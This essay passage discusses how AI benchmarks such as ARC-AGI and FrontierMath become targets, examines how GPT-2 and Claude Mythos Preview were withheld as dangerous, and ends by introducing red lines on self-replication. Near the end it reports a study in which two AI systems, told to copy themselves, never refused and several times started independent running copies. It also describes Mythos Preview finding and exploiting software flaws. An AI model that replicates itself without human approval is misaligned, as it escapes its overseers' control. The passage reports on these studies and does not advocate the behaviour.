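Benchmarks can measure partial progress, which Hayes and Ford complained the Turing test could not do. A critic who thinks AI cannot do something writes a few hundred small tasks that require it, checks that ordinary people can do them, sets a rule for marking the answers and publishes the scores of the best current systems. This replaces the claim that AI cannot do something with a score, such as 5% for the best system.

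A benchmark score is a much easier target than a written claim that AI cannot do something. A developer can change a model, run the tasks again the same afternoon and see whether the score has risen from 5% to 7%, without convincing the critic or knowing why the critic cared. The developer can also put the score in a product announcement, beside those of competitors. And because a computer does the marking, a sponsor can offer a prize without worrying that human judges will mistake a person for a machine.

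ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests whose makers have conflicting aims. They have offered large prizes to anyone who can beat the tests, but they have also tried to stop AI companies from practising for them.

### Chollet's puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of the ARC benchmark in 2019, together with a paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper on the latest version, summarises his argument. Chollet proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how good it is at any particular task. With enough practice, a system can become skilled even if it learns inefficiently. AlphaGo practised on far more games than a person could ever play, so its skill at Go is little indication of how fast it would learn something else. Chollet wanted a test that practice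 would not help with.

Each of his puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to work out the rule (for example, fill in every enclosed shape) and apply it to a new grid. This requires only very basic knowledge, such as the idea that objects hold together. Every puzzle has its own rule, so old answers don't help, and a handful of examples is too few for methods that learn from thousands. Official scores come from puzzles that the developers have not seen.

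Language models did very badly for several years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and the much more capable GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, according to Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize. Cruder programs did better. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams and $20,000 in prizes, the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Together, the teams solved 49% this way, so the test was never quite as resistant to brute force as Chollet had hoped.

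In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop started the ARC Prize, offering more than $1 million. The best score in the contest rose from 33% to 55.5% in a few months, but nobody reached the 85% needed for the main prize. When announcing the winners, ARC Prize (2024) said it knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had "shifted priorities" to work on the puzzles, and had heard from several large companies that had begun internal efforts.

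This is unusually direct evidence that a benchmark became a target, because people changed what they were working on after the prize appeared. The evidence comes from the organisers, who had an interest in seeming influential. But the startup MindsAI, which had the highest score, gave up its claim to a prize by keeping its method private. The organisers took this as a sign that prizes for open work did not suit such companies, which presumably wanted the ability, or the reputation for it, more than they wanted $25,000.

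### o3 and the first version

According to the same announcement, the puzzles' survival through five months of scrutiny, with $1 million on offer, was strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist". On 20 December 2024 the organisers reported that o3, a new OpenAI model, had scored 75.7% within their $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

o3 cost about $26 per puzzle in the cheaper run and $4,560 in the other, while a person would solve one for about $5. The contest's prize required a cheap, open program, so o3 could not have won it. Still, Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and not just brute force. o3 is a *reasoning model*, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Chollet thought this let it put together a new method for an unfamiliar puzzle, while older models could only retrieve one they had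 already learned.

OpenAI told the organisers that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Chollet had published those puzzles for training, so this was within the rules, but it shows that OpenAI was paying attention to the test. Nobody outside the company could tell how much the training helped, because the organisers had not tested a version without it. OpenAI released a different version of o3 the following April.

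The prize probably did not cause reasoning models. Chollet points out that Hassabis had hinted in June 2023, a year before the prize began, that DeepMind was researching a similar idea. A model that can reason is also useful for mathematics and programming, which gave companies a much larger incentive than solving coloured-grid puzzles. ARC-AGI gave OpenAI a public way to show that its models had improved, on a test that earlier language models had failed for years.

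### Practising with lookalikes

By then the first version was approaching *saturation*, the point at which the best systems score so high that a benchmark can no longer distinguish them. The organisers released a second version in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, and people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest and that the best entry scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle.

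Companies with more computing power moved faster. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles by adding its own prompts and code to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 89.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by June 2026 and 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 that November.

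The organisers suspect that practice explains part of this. Although the test puzzles are hidden, a developer can have a model invent similar ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says this can produce millions of puzzles. After that much practice, few of the hidden puzzles differ much from ones the model has already seen. This is a subtler case of Goodhart's law than memorising the answers, because the model does learn to reason, though mostly about coloured grids.

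The organisers' evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. The puzzle files store each colour as a number, and the organisers' prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stood for which colour. Yet the model correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Gemini had evidently learned from ARC-AGI data. This does not show that Google trained it for the test, since the puzzles had been public for years, and the organisers accept that the exposure may have been incidental.

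### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games, of which 110 are hidden. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that a player would have to learn each game by experimenting.

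The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical person finishes a level in *h* actions and an AI system takes *a*, the system's score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²

with a small bonus for doing better than the person. A system that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones. In the official tests of companies' models, the organisers stop an attempt at five times the typical human number, when finishing the level would earn at most 4% anyway.

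The squared penalty makes blind searching almost worthless. In a 2025 trial contest, the winning program, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% by focusing on actions that changed the image. Its maker, Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, told the podcaster Scarfe why its results collapsed once the organisers began scoring efficiency.

ARC Prize's launch announcement, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), put humans at 100% and the leading AI at 0.26%. The 100% means only that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt at the 25 public games, and people finished 145 of 342, or about 42%. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48%. A system that scored 50% would therefore be doing about as well as an ordinary person, although the announcement makes that score sound like half the human level.

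The organisers then loosened the scoring by comparing systems with the median player instead of the second-best. That is probably why the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, dated April, reports a score of 0.50% for the best launch model. The models did very poorly at these games under both scoring methods.

In the spring the organisers examined 160 attempts by two newer models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the mistakes. The models recognised that a key rotated an object but not what the rotation was for. They misidentified unfamiliar games as Tetris or Frogger. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, then got stuck on the second level, where the error mattered. Collins thought a field could use this kind of criticism.

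### What the model was allowed to remember

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. The score puzzled the company because the model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the organisers' analysis inspired its staff to look at the attempts themselves. They concluded that the harness caused much of the trouble.

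The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise the record when it grew too long, as OpenAI's products do. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

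This was awkward for the organisers, whose official leaderboard was meant to "discount score increases that come from direct targeting". They wanted to know how a system copes with something nobody prepared it for, so they excluded both systems trained on lookalike games and harnesses that contained advice about the games. Results from a Duke University harness supported this policy. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so the high score depended heavily on the harness designers' knowledge of certain games.

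Other developers found the same thing on a larger scale. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) described their method in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. They did not change the models. But the public games are easier than the hidden ones, and the team replayed any game with a weak score using a second model and kept the better result.

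OpenAI's settings were different because they contained nothing about the games, and any customer could turn them on for any long task. The organisers had predicted that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up in companies' own products. In September they decided to publish two scores, one with their standard harness and one with a "provider adapter" that lets a company's model use its own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

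| System (2026) | Games | Standard harness | Company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI at launch, March | Hidden | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Hidden | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Hidden | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Neither the 7.8% nor the 62.7% score on the hidden games used the adapter, so the rise came from the model itself, which had become much better in about two months. Memory largely explains the rest of the gap. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the organisers allowed. It scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning.

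The fairer score depends on the comparison. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the adapter seems better for comparing Astra with them. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it is the same for all their models. The organisers also think that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence, by which they mean a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently) should succeed even with the standard harness.

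Astra's results also contradicted the organisers' expectation before the launch that efficiency would remain "a dividing line between humans and AI", because even a system that finished a game might need far more exploration than a person. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers now say that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. Astra still cost much more, at roughly $340 for each of the 55 hidden games ($19,000 for the run), while the organisers paid people about $13 per game.

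The forecast proved wrong in less than six months, even though the organisers who made it had designed the test and studied the models' errors closely. It was a sensible forecast, because the models of early 2026 explored badly and the organisers assumed that this weakness would fade more slowly than others.

OpenAI's staff were trying to raise the score five weeks before Astra's result appeared, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken at the launch event in March, but it is not known whether they trained Astra with these games in mind. Google and Anthropic both passed 97% within ten weeks of OpenAI, which could reflect either a general advance or three companies preparing for the same well-known test. Smaller models did not reach similar scores. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the second version and 2.55% on the third, so skill at the older puzzles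 evidently does not carry over to the games by itself.

### The prizes of 2026

The contest, by contrast, encourages targeting. One of ARC Prize's stated goals for 2026 is to "accelerate the discovery of AGI", and it put up $2 million in prizes for that purpose. ARC Prize (2026) explains that it offered halfway prizes to give people an incentive to push new ideas further. Entrants must publish their methods and run their programs on limited hardware without internet access, so they cannot simply query GPT-6.

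*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation released on 4 December. The two competitions drew 8,466 teams in total. Four teams scored above 85% on the second version, where the previous year's winner had scored 24%, and Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. Tufa Labs won the competition on the third version with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for that version went unclaimed. Faisal also gives newer scores for the companies' models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness at 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with it and 100% with the adapter.

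The contestants were plainly aiming at the benchmark, and the prize had attracted many of them and paid for clever engineering. But much of their improvement came from underlying models that had improved for other reasons. Tufa Labs, which won the first halfway prize in June, said that its gains came from better underlying models and from letting the model see images, and that hand-made tools hurt performance. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards. It was built around a free language model that Frieder's team compressed to fit the permitted hardware and, for one entry in each competition, trained further. Frieder credits the result to many choices together rather than to any single one.

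### FrontierMath

An AI developer paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had mathematicians write very hard problems for it whose answers a computer can check. The best score on the hardest set, Tier 4, was about 5% when that set launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch withheld some as a check. Many people learned of the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3's score on an earlier set of problems. Some mathematicians who had written problems were unhappy that they hadn't been told. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems and solutions it could see. Even without training on them, a company with that access knows which kinds of mathematics its models still fail at.

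This counts as a target by any reasonable definition, because OpenAI spent money on a measure of what its models could not do. The benchmark may have shown OpenAI what to improve, but the score reflects an ability that extends well beyond it. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had already settled the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, and in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, another company's model. Nobody could have trained either model on the answers, because both problems were still unsolved.

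### Two lists by Gary Marcus

A list that a sceptic fixed in advance helps to correct for selective memory, since nobody can quietly drop the items that held up.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has made two lists of things AI cannot yet do, each for a bet. In 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet and named five things that AI would still be unable to do by then. Musk did not accept. At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left a policy job at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The second list keeps four of the original five tasks and omits working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

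| Item | List | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | 2024 | Largely achieved |
| Turn arbitrary written proofs into a form a computer can check | Both | Close, with room to argue over "arbitrary" |
| Follow a new film and explain what is going on | Both | Disputed |
| Read a novel and answer questions about it reliably | Both | Disputed |
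| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Both | Disputed |
| Write biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | 2024 | Disputed |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | 2024 | Disputed |
| Make Nobel-level, paradigm-shifting discoveries | 2024 | Disputed |
| Write Pulitzer-level books with little human help | 2024 | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays with little human help | 2024 | Not shown |
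| Cook competently in any kitchen | 2022 | Not shown |

These verdicts are rough, and the bet's judges may disagree. The games item has the best evidence: Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is impressive evidence for the second item, since it is written in a language that a computer can check line by line. But Marcus wrote "arbitrary proofs", so a determined sceptic could ask for more examples.

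Most of the disputes are about reliability. Models already read novels, write legal briefs and produce long programs, but one excellent example would not show whether they do so without mistakes. The discoveries item is hard to judge because, although the Riemann hypothesis was one of the most famous open problems, there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and proving an old conjecture need not create a new paradigm.

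Neither list is much evidence that developers took their goals from Marcus. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains AI's advances more simply, saying that companies can automate work when the model knows enough about the subject and a computer can tell exactly whether an answer is right, and that they will start where they expect a return. Proofs, programs and games come with a way of checking answers, while obituaries and screenplays do not. If companies had been working through Marcus's items because he challenged them to, the obituaries should have received about as much attention as the code.

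The lists are also less inviting than a benchmark, because developers can't test a model against a criterion like "Pulitzer-level" overnight and measure a two-point gain.

### Recording progress or directing it

One objection is that benchmarks record general progress much more than they direct it. Companies build better models because they want to sell them, and scores on nearly every test rise as a result. The gains that ARC-AGI contestants got from better free models support this view, as do the mathematical proofs that were not in any benchmark. The objection seems right about the broad direction of the leading companies, but it is less convincing about the startups that rearranged their plans in 2024 or OpenAI's decision to pay for FrontierMath.

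Scores also depend heavily on the choice of test and harness, however. If they measured only general ability, models that did about equally well on one test should do about equally well on the next. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, two models from July 2026, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, scored 92.5% and 90.4% on the second version of ARC-AGI. On the third version, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times as much as GPT-5.6. Part of that gap may come from the standard harness, which OpenAI's own experiment showed to be a poor fit for its model.

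Even the games leave out much of what real work requires. ARC Prize itself says they have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Companies that train mainly on tasks a computer can mark may well get models that are better at such tasks than at open-ended work, even if the companies never looked at a particular test.

The ARC Prize Foundation is now trying to measure some of what is missing. Faisal reports that a fourth version of its benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones. In its report on Astra, ARC Prize also said it was exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Some campaigners and legislators want to prohibit such self-improvement. They could use a good benchmark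 to see how close it was, but every developer would also have a score to try to raise.

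## Models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

A developer that withholds a model as too dangerous also tells its rivals that such a model can be built. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote passable news stories, and Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which found and exploited security flaws in software. Two students copied GPT-2 partly because OpenAI had withheld it. OpenAI announced a cybersecurity model a week after Anthropic's announcement. Journalists called it a response, but OpenAI had started its restricted cybersecurity programme two months earlier.

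### GPT-2 and its copies

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. The company published a much smaller version of the model and a paper on the method, but withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. It called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway, but hoped to gain time for a discussion.

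GPT-2 was impressive for 2019 but unreliable. About half of its passages on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI then released larger versions with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

One of the people who copied GPT-2 was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800, mostly in April and May. Google provided the expensive part, about a week on a large cluster of its AI chips, through a programme that lends computing to researchers. Leahy planned to publish his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

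*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, says Leahy changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His copy also turned out to be poor. On one test, OpenAI's model had a perplexity of 8.6 and Leahy's had 109. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. In his *Addendum*, Leahy says he doubts that his model wrote any better than the smallest version OpenAI had released. He still held it back because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model.

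Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, did publish their copy, after OpenAI's August release. In *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, they and their colleagues put the cost of the computing at about $50,000, though Google again provided it. On most tests, their model's perplexity was similar to the original's. They said they wanted others to be able to build on the model, and argued that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. They also wanted to show that OpenAI's strategy depended on copying being difficult, and that it wasn't difficult.

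Withholding GPT-2 clearly made it a target, since Gokaslan and Cohen would not have needed a copy if OpenAI had released the original. But they objected to the lack of access, and the danger seems to have mattered to them mainly as OpenAI's excuse. The response to GPT-3 supports this reading, since keeping that model closed was enough to attract imitators without an announcement about fake news. In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3 to itself and sold access to it, and Leahy and some friends set out to build an open equivalent. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, he says the project began half as a joke, because they thought it would be fun, and that he wanted researchers to be able to study such models from the inside.

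Large developers had other reasons to build on GPT-2. It had set records on several standard language tests, and its paper explained how to build a similar model. In August 2019 Nvidia trained a version with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times as many as the model OpenAI was withholding. Hugging Face, a language software company, and the team behind a similar model called Grover also copied OpenAI's caution by withholding their largest versions for a time.

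### Who took notice of the warning

A danger warning may also give ideas to people who want to do harm. OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding and there was no sign that they had misused it. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted this discussion, which had declined by mid-May. So the warning probably interested some of the people OpenAI was worried about, though apparently not ones who could act on it. OpenAI could not learn much about governments or skilled criminals from this monitoring.

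OpenAI released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, barely above the 6.72 for the version already available. Another group had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. By November other developers had released larger models, so waiting longer would have protected little.

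The worry about GPT-2 was premature but not foolish. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that OpenAI had used the model to make "some very confident claims" about safety and policy. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's conclusion that someone can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a model as good as GPT-2 for around $20.

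### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic made a more specific claim about Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that some had survived decades of human review.

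Anthropic restricted the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to find and repair the flaws first. It hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous requests.

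Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for these capabilities, and that they came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since a company would rather not admit to training a model to carry out attacks. But the explanation is plausible, because repairing code requires working out how it fails. In one test, Anthropic's previous model turned known browser flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

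Outside tests mostly supported the claim. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model was a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving rapidly. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably carry out attacks by itself on well-defended networks.

### The rivals' dates

If Anthropic's announcement had told rivals what to build, their programmes should have begun after it. OpenAI's did not.

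| Date | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | Starts testing its models' cyber abilities and giving grants to defenders |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" cybersecurity rating, and opens a programme for vetted users |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic | Announces Mythos Preview and restricts access to it |
| 14 April 2026 | OpenAI | Announces GPT-5.4-Cyber and extends its programme to thousands of people |
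| By the end of May 2026 | OpenAI | Offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to a smaller group of vetted defenders |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Releases Mythos 5 |
| 6 October 2026 | Anthropic | Opens three levels of access for security professionals |

In February, OpenAI launched a programme that let people who proved their identity do security work that the model would otherwise refuse. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the programme, and in it OpenAI predicted that many models with such skills would soon be widely available. GPT-5.4-Cyber looked like a reply to Mythos Preview because it appeared only a week later. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called it in effect "a direct response" to Project Glasswing. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) called it OpenAI's answer to Mythos, though Willison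 admitted that he had missed the February programme.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the April announcement, says the company was preparing for more capable models of its own over the next few months. It also argues that nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The announcement never mentions Anthropic, but this seems to refer to Anthropic's recent choice of about fifty organisations to receive Claude Mythos Preview.

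OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber by further training an existing model to refuse less and do more security work. Adjusting a model takes much less time than building one, so Anthropic's news may have hurried the launch or influenced how OpenAI presented it, but it is very unlikely to have started the work. GPT-5.5, the next full model, was also almost certainly in development before 7 April, since OpenAI released it within two months.

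Google competes with Anthropic but was also one of its launch partners, so it could try Mythos Preview. It had its own programme for finding software flaws with AI well before then. In November 2024 it announced that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

Rivals' models would probably have improved at security work without the Mythos Preview announcement, because companies were already competing to sell models that write software, and better programming also made the models better at security work. OpenAI also cites progress in programming as the reason it had to strengthen its safeguards. But it deliberately trained GPT-5.4-Cyber for security skills, which makes cybersecurity a target in its own right. OpenAI's stated reason is demand from defenders, who need many of the same skills as attackers.

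Cybersecurity tests have also begun to work like ordinary benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen of them into one index, using scores from public leaderboards and from developers' safety reports and launch posts. Anthropic's launch post for Mythos 5 reported a 36.7% success rate at completing simulated attacks, up from 29.2% for Mythos Preview. When a developer publishes such a figure to show how seriously it takes a danger, it also gives its competitors a score to beat.

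### Warnings as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on the hype it attacks. He was criticizing academics and journalists who accept a company's grandest claims about its product but recast the promised benefits as dangers. Their readers still come away believing that the product is extraordinarily powerful. A company that warns about its own model can give the public the same impression.

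Other researchers immediately accused OpenAI of wanting media attention, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an article on the site of the teaching organisation fast.ai. OpenAI's announcement that it would withhold the model ended by mentioning that the company was hiring. The digital-rights group EFF objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped to make Grover and had also released it gradually, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the careful process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

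Anthropic's announcement could also be read as an advertisement. It gave the price participants would pay once their free use ran out. Anthropic also published a 244-page report on the model, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

One reply is that the flaws were real and defenders repaired some of them. Anthropic couldn't describe most of its findings in April, because more than 99% were still unrepaired and describing them would have helped attackers. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld reports, so that when it releases one, anyone can check that it was written before the announcement. OpenAI offered nothing like this in 2019, and perhaps couldn't have, because possible propaganda is much harder to document than a software flaw.

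Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities "aren't just 'hype'". On its index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to thirteen months, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The index mostly measures how well a model can exploit flaws, and Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding them. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic's free credits had also funded far more searching. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, used the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

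Vinsel's complaint fits GPT-2 better than Mythos Preview, because in 2019 the press had to take most of the danger on trust. But the complaint is not a good test of whether a warning is honest. Anthropic's claim was largely true and surely also helped its reputation. A company whose products really are dangerous can hardly say so without also saying that they are powerful.

### What a "High" rating tells people

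Even a rating meant as a warning can attract customers. OpenAI's safety framework has a cybersecurity threshold called High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines it as the level at which a model removes current limits on the scale of cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI may sell a model at that level only with extra safeguards.

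OpenAI had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level. It used three tests as early warnings, covering the ability to find and exploit flaws, to run a whole attack, and to do so consistently. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all, so OpenAI applied the safeguards as a precaution. In at least one area, the improvement was small. The previous model had fallen short on consistency with a score of 87% on OpenAI's test, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%.

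Customers could take the rating as praise or as a nuisance. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, attributed both the model's lead over competitors and its danger to the same skill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on social media that this was the company's "first model that hits 'high'". Paying ChatGPT users could write software with the model at once, but because of the rating, developers who wanted to build it into their own products had to wait, and security researchers risked having legitimate work blocked unless they went through vetting.

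OpenAI rated a model High without proof, which suggests that the usual temptation to score low was weak or that caution outweighed it. Less generously, the rating may have done little commercial harm, because vetted customers could still buy what they wanted and everyone else learned how capable the model was. Both explanations may be true. Any prestige is likely to fade, since OpenAI soon rated GPT-5.4 High too, and the rating won't help anyone choose between new models if they all receive it.

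For a regulator, a High rating should mean that the company accepts that its model might help with serious attacks and has promised particular safeguards. Officials can check those safeguards, especially where the law draws on companies' own frameworks. The rating is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, because it covers everything from models that narrowly passed OpenAI's early-warning tests to models far beyond them, and OpenAI chose both the tests and the pass marks. The UK institute's results are more useful for comparing companies, because the institute ran the same kinds of tests on models from several of them and had nothing to sell.

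## Self-replication, self-improvement and superintelligence

Anthropic and OpenAI both want AI systems that can do AI research, whereas neither presented cyberattacks as something it wanted. OpenAI has set dates for building AI systems that can do research, yet both companies also list this ability as a danger in their safety frameworks. Some of the best-known scientists in the field would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human approval and help.

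### The Beijing red lines

AI scientists from China and the West, including Stuart Russell and the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the scientists compared the cooperation they wanted to Cold War efforts to avert nuclear war. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they proposed a short list of red lines. The first was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". This rule covered both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

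The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that Chinese officials were enthusiastic when the scientists presented the list to them. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records that participants at the first of these meetings, in 2023, had already asked for red lines that would trigger a system's shutdown if crossed. Later in 2024, the group added in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that developers should have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross such lines.

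The Beijing sentence covers both self-replication and self-improvement, which have very different commercial value. Few customers want software that copies itself without permission, and a company that sells access to a model has good reason to prevent copies. But every developer would like its models to speed up work on their successors. If developers pursue abilities simply because they are red lines, they should have pursued both. If money matters more, they should have pursued self-improvement and mostly ignored self-replication.

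### The Fudan experiment

In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing meeting, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed the line on copying, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They told two AI systems to replicate themselves and gave each ten attempts, and neither system ever refused. An attempt succeeded if the system, without human help, started a second system that could do the same things and ran separately from the first. The system that ran on a Meta model succeeded five times, and the one that ran on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba succeeded nine times.

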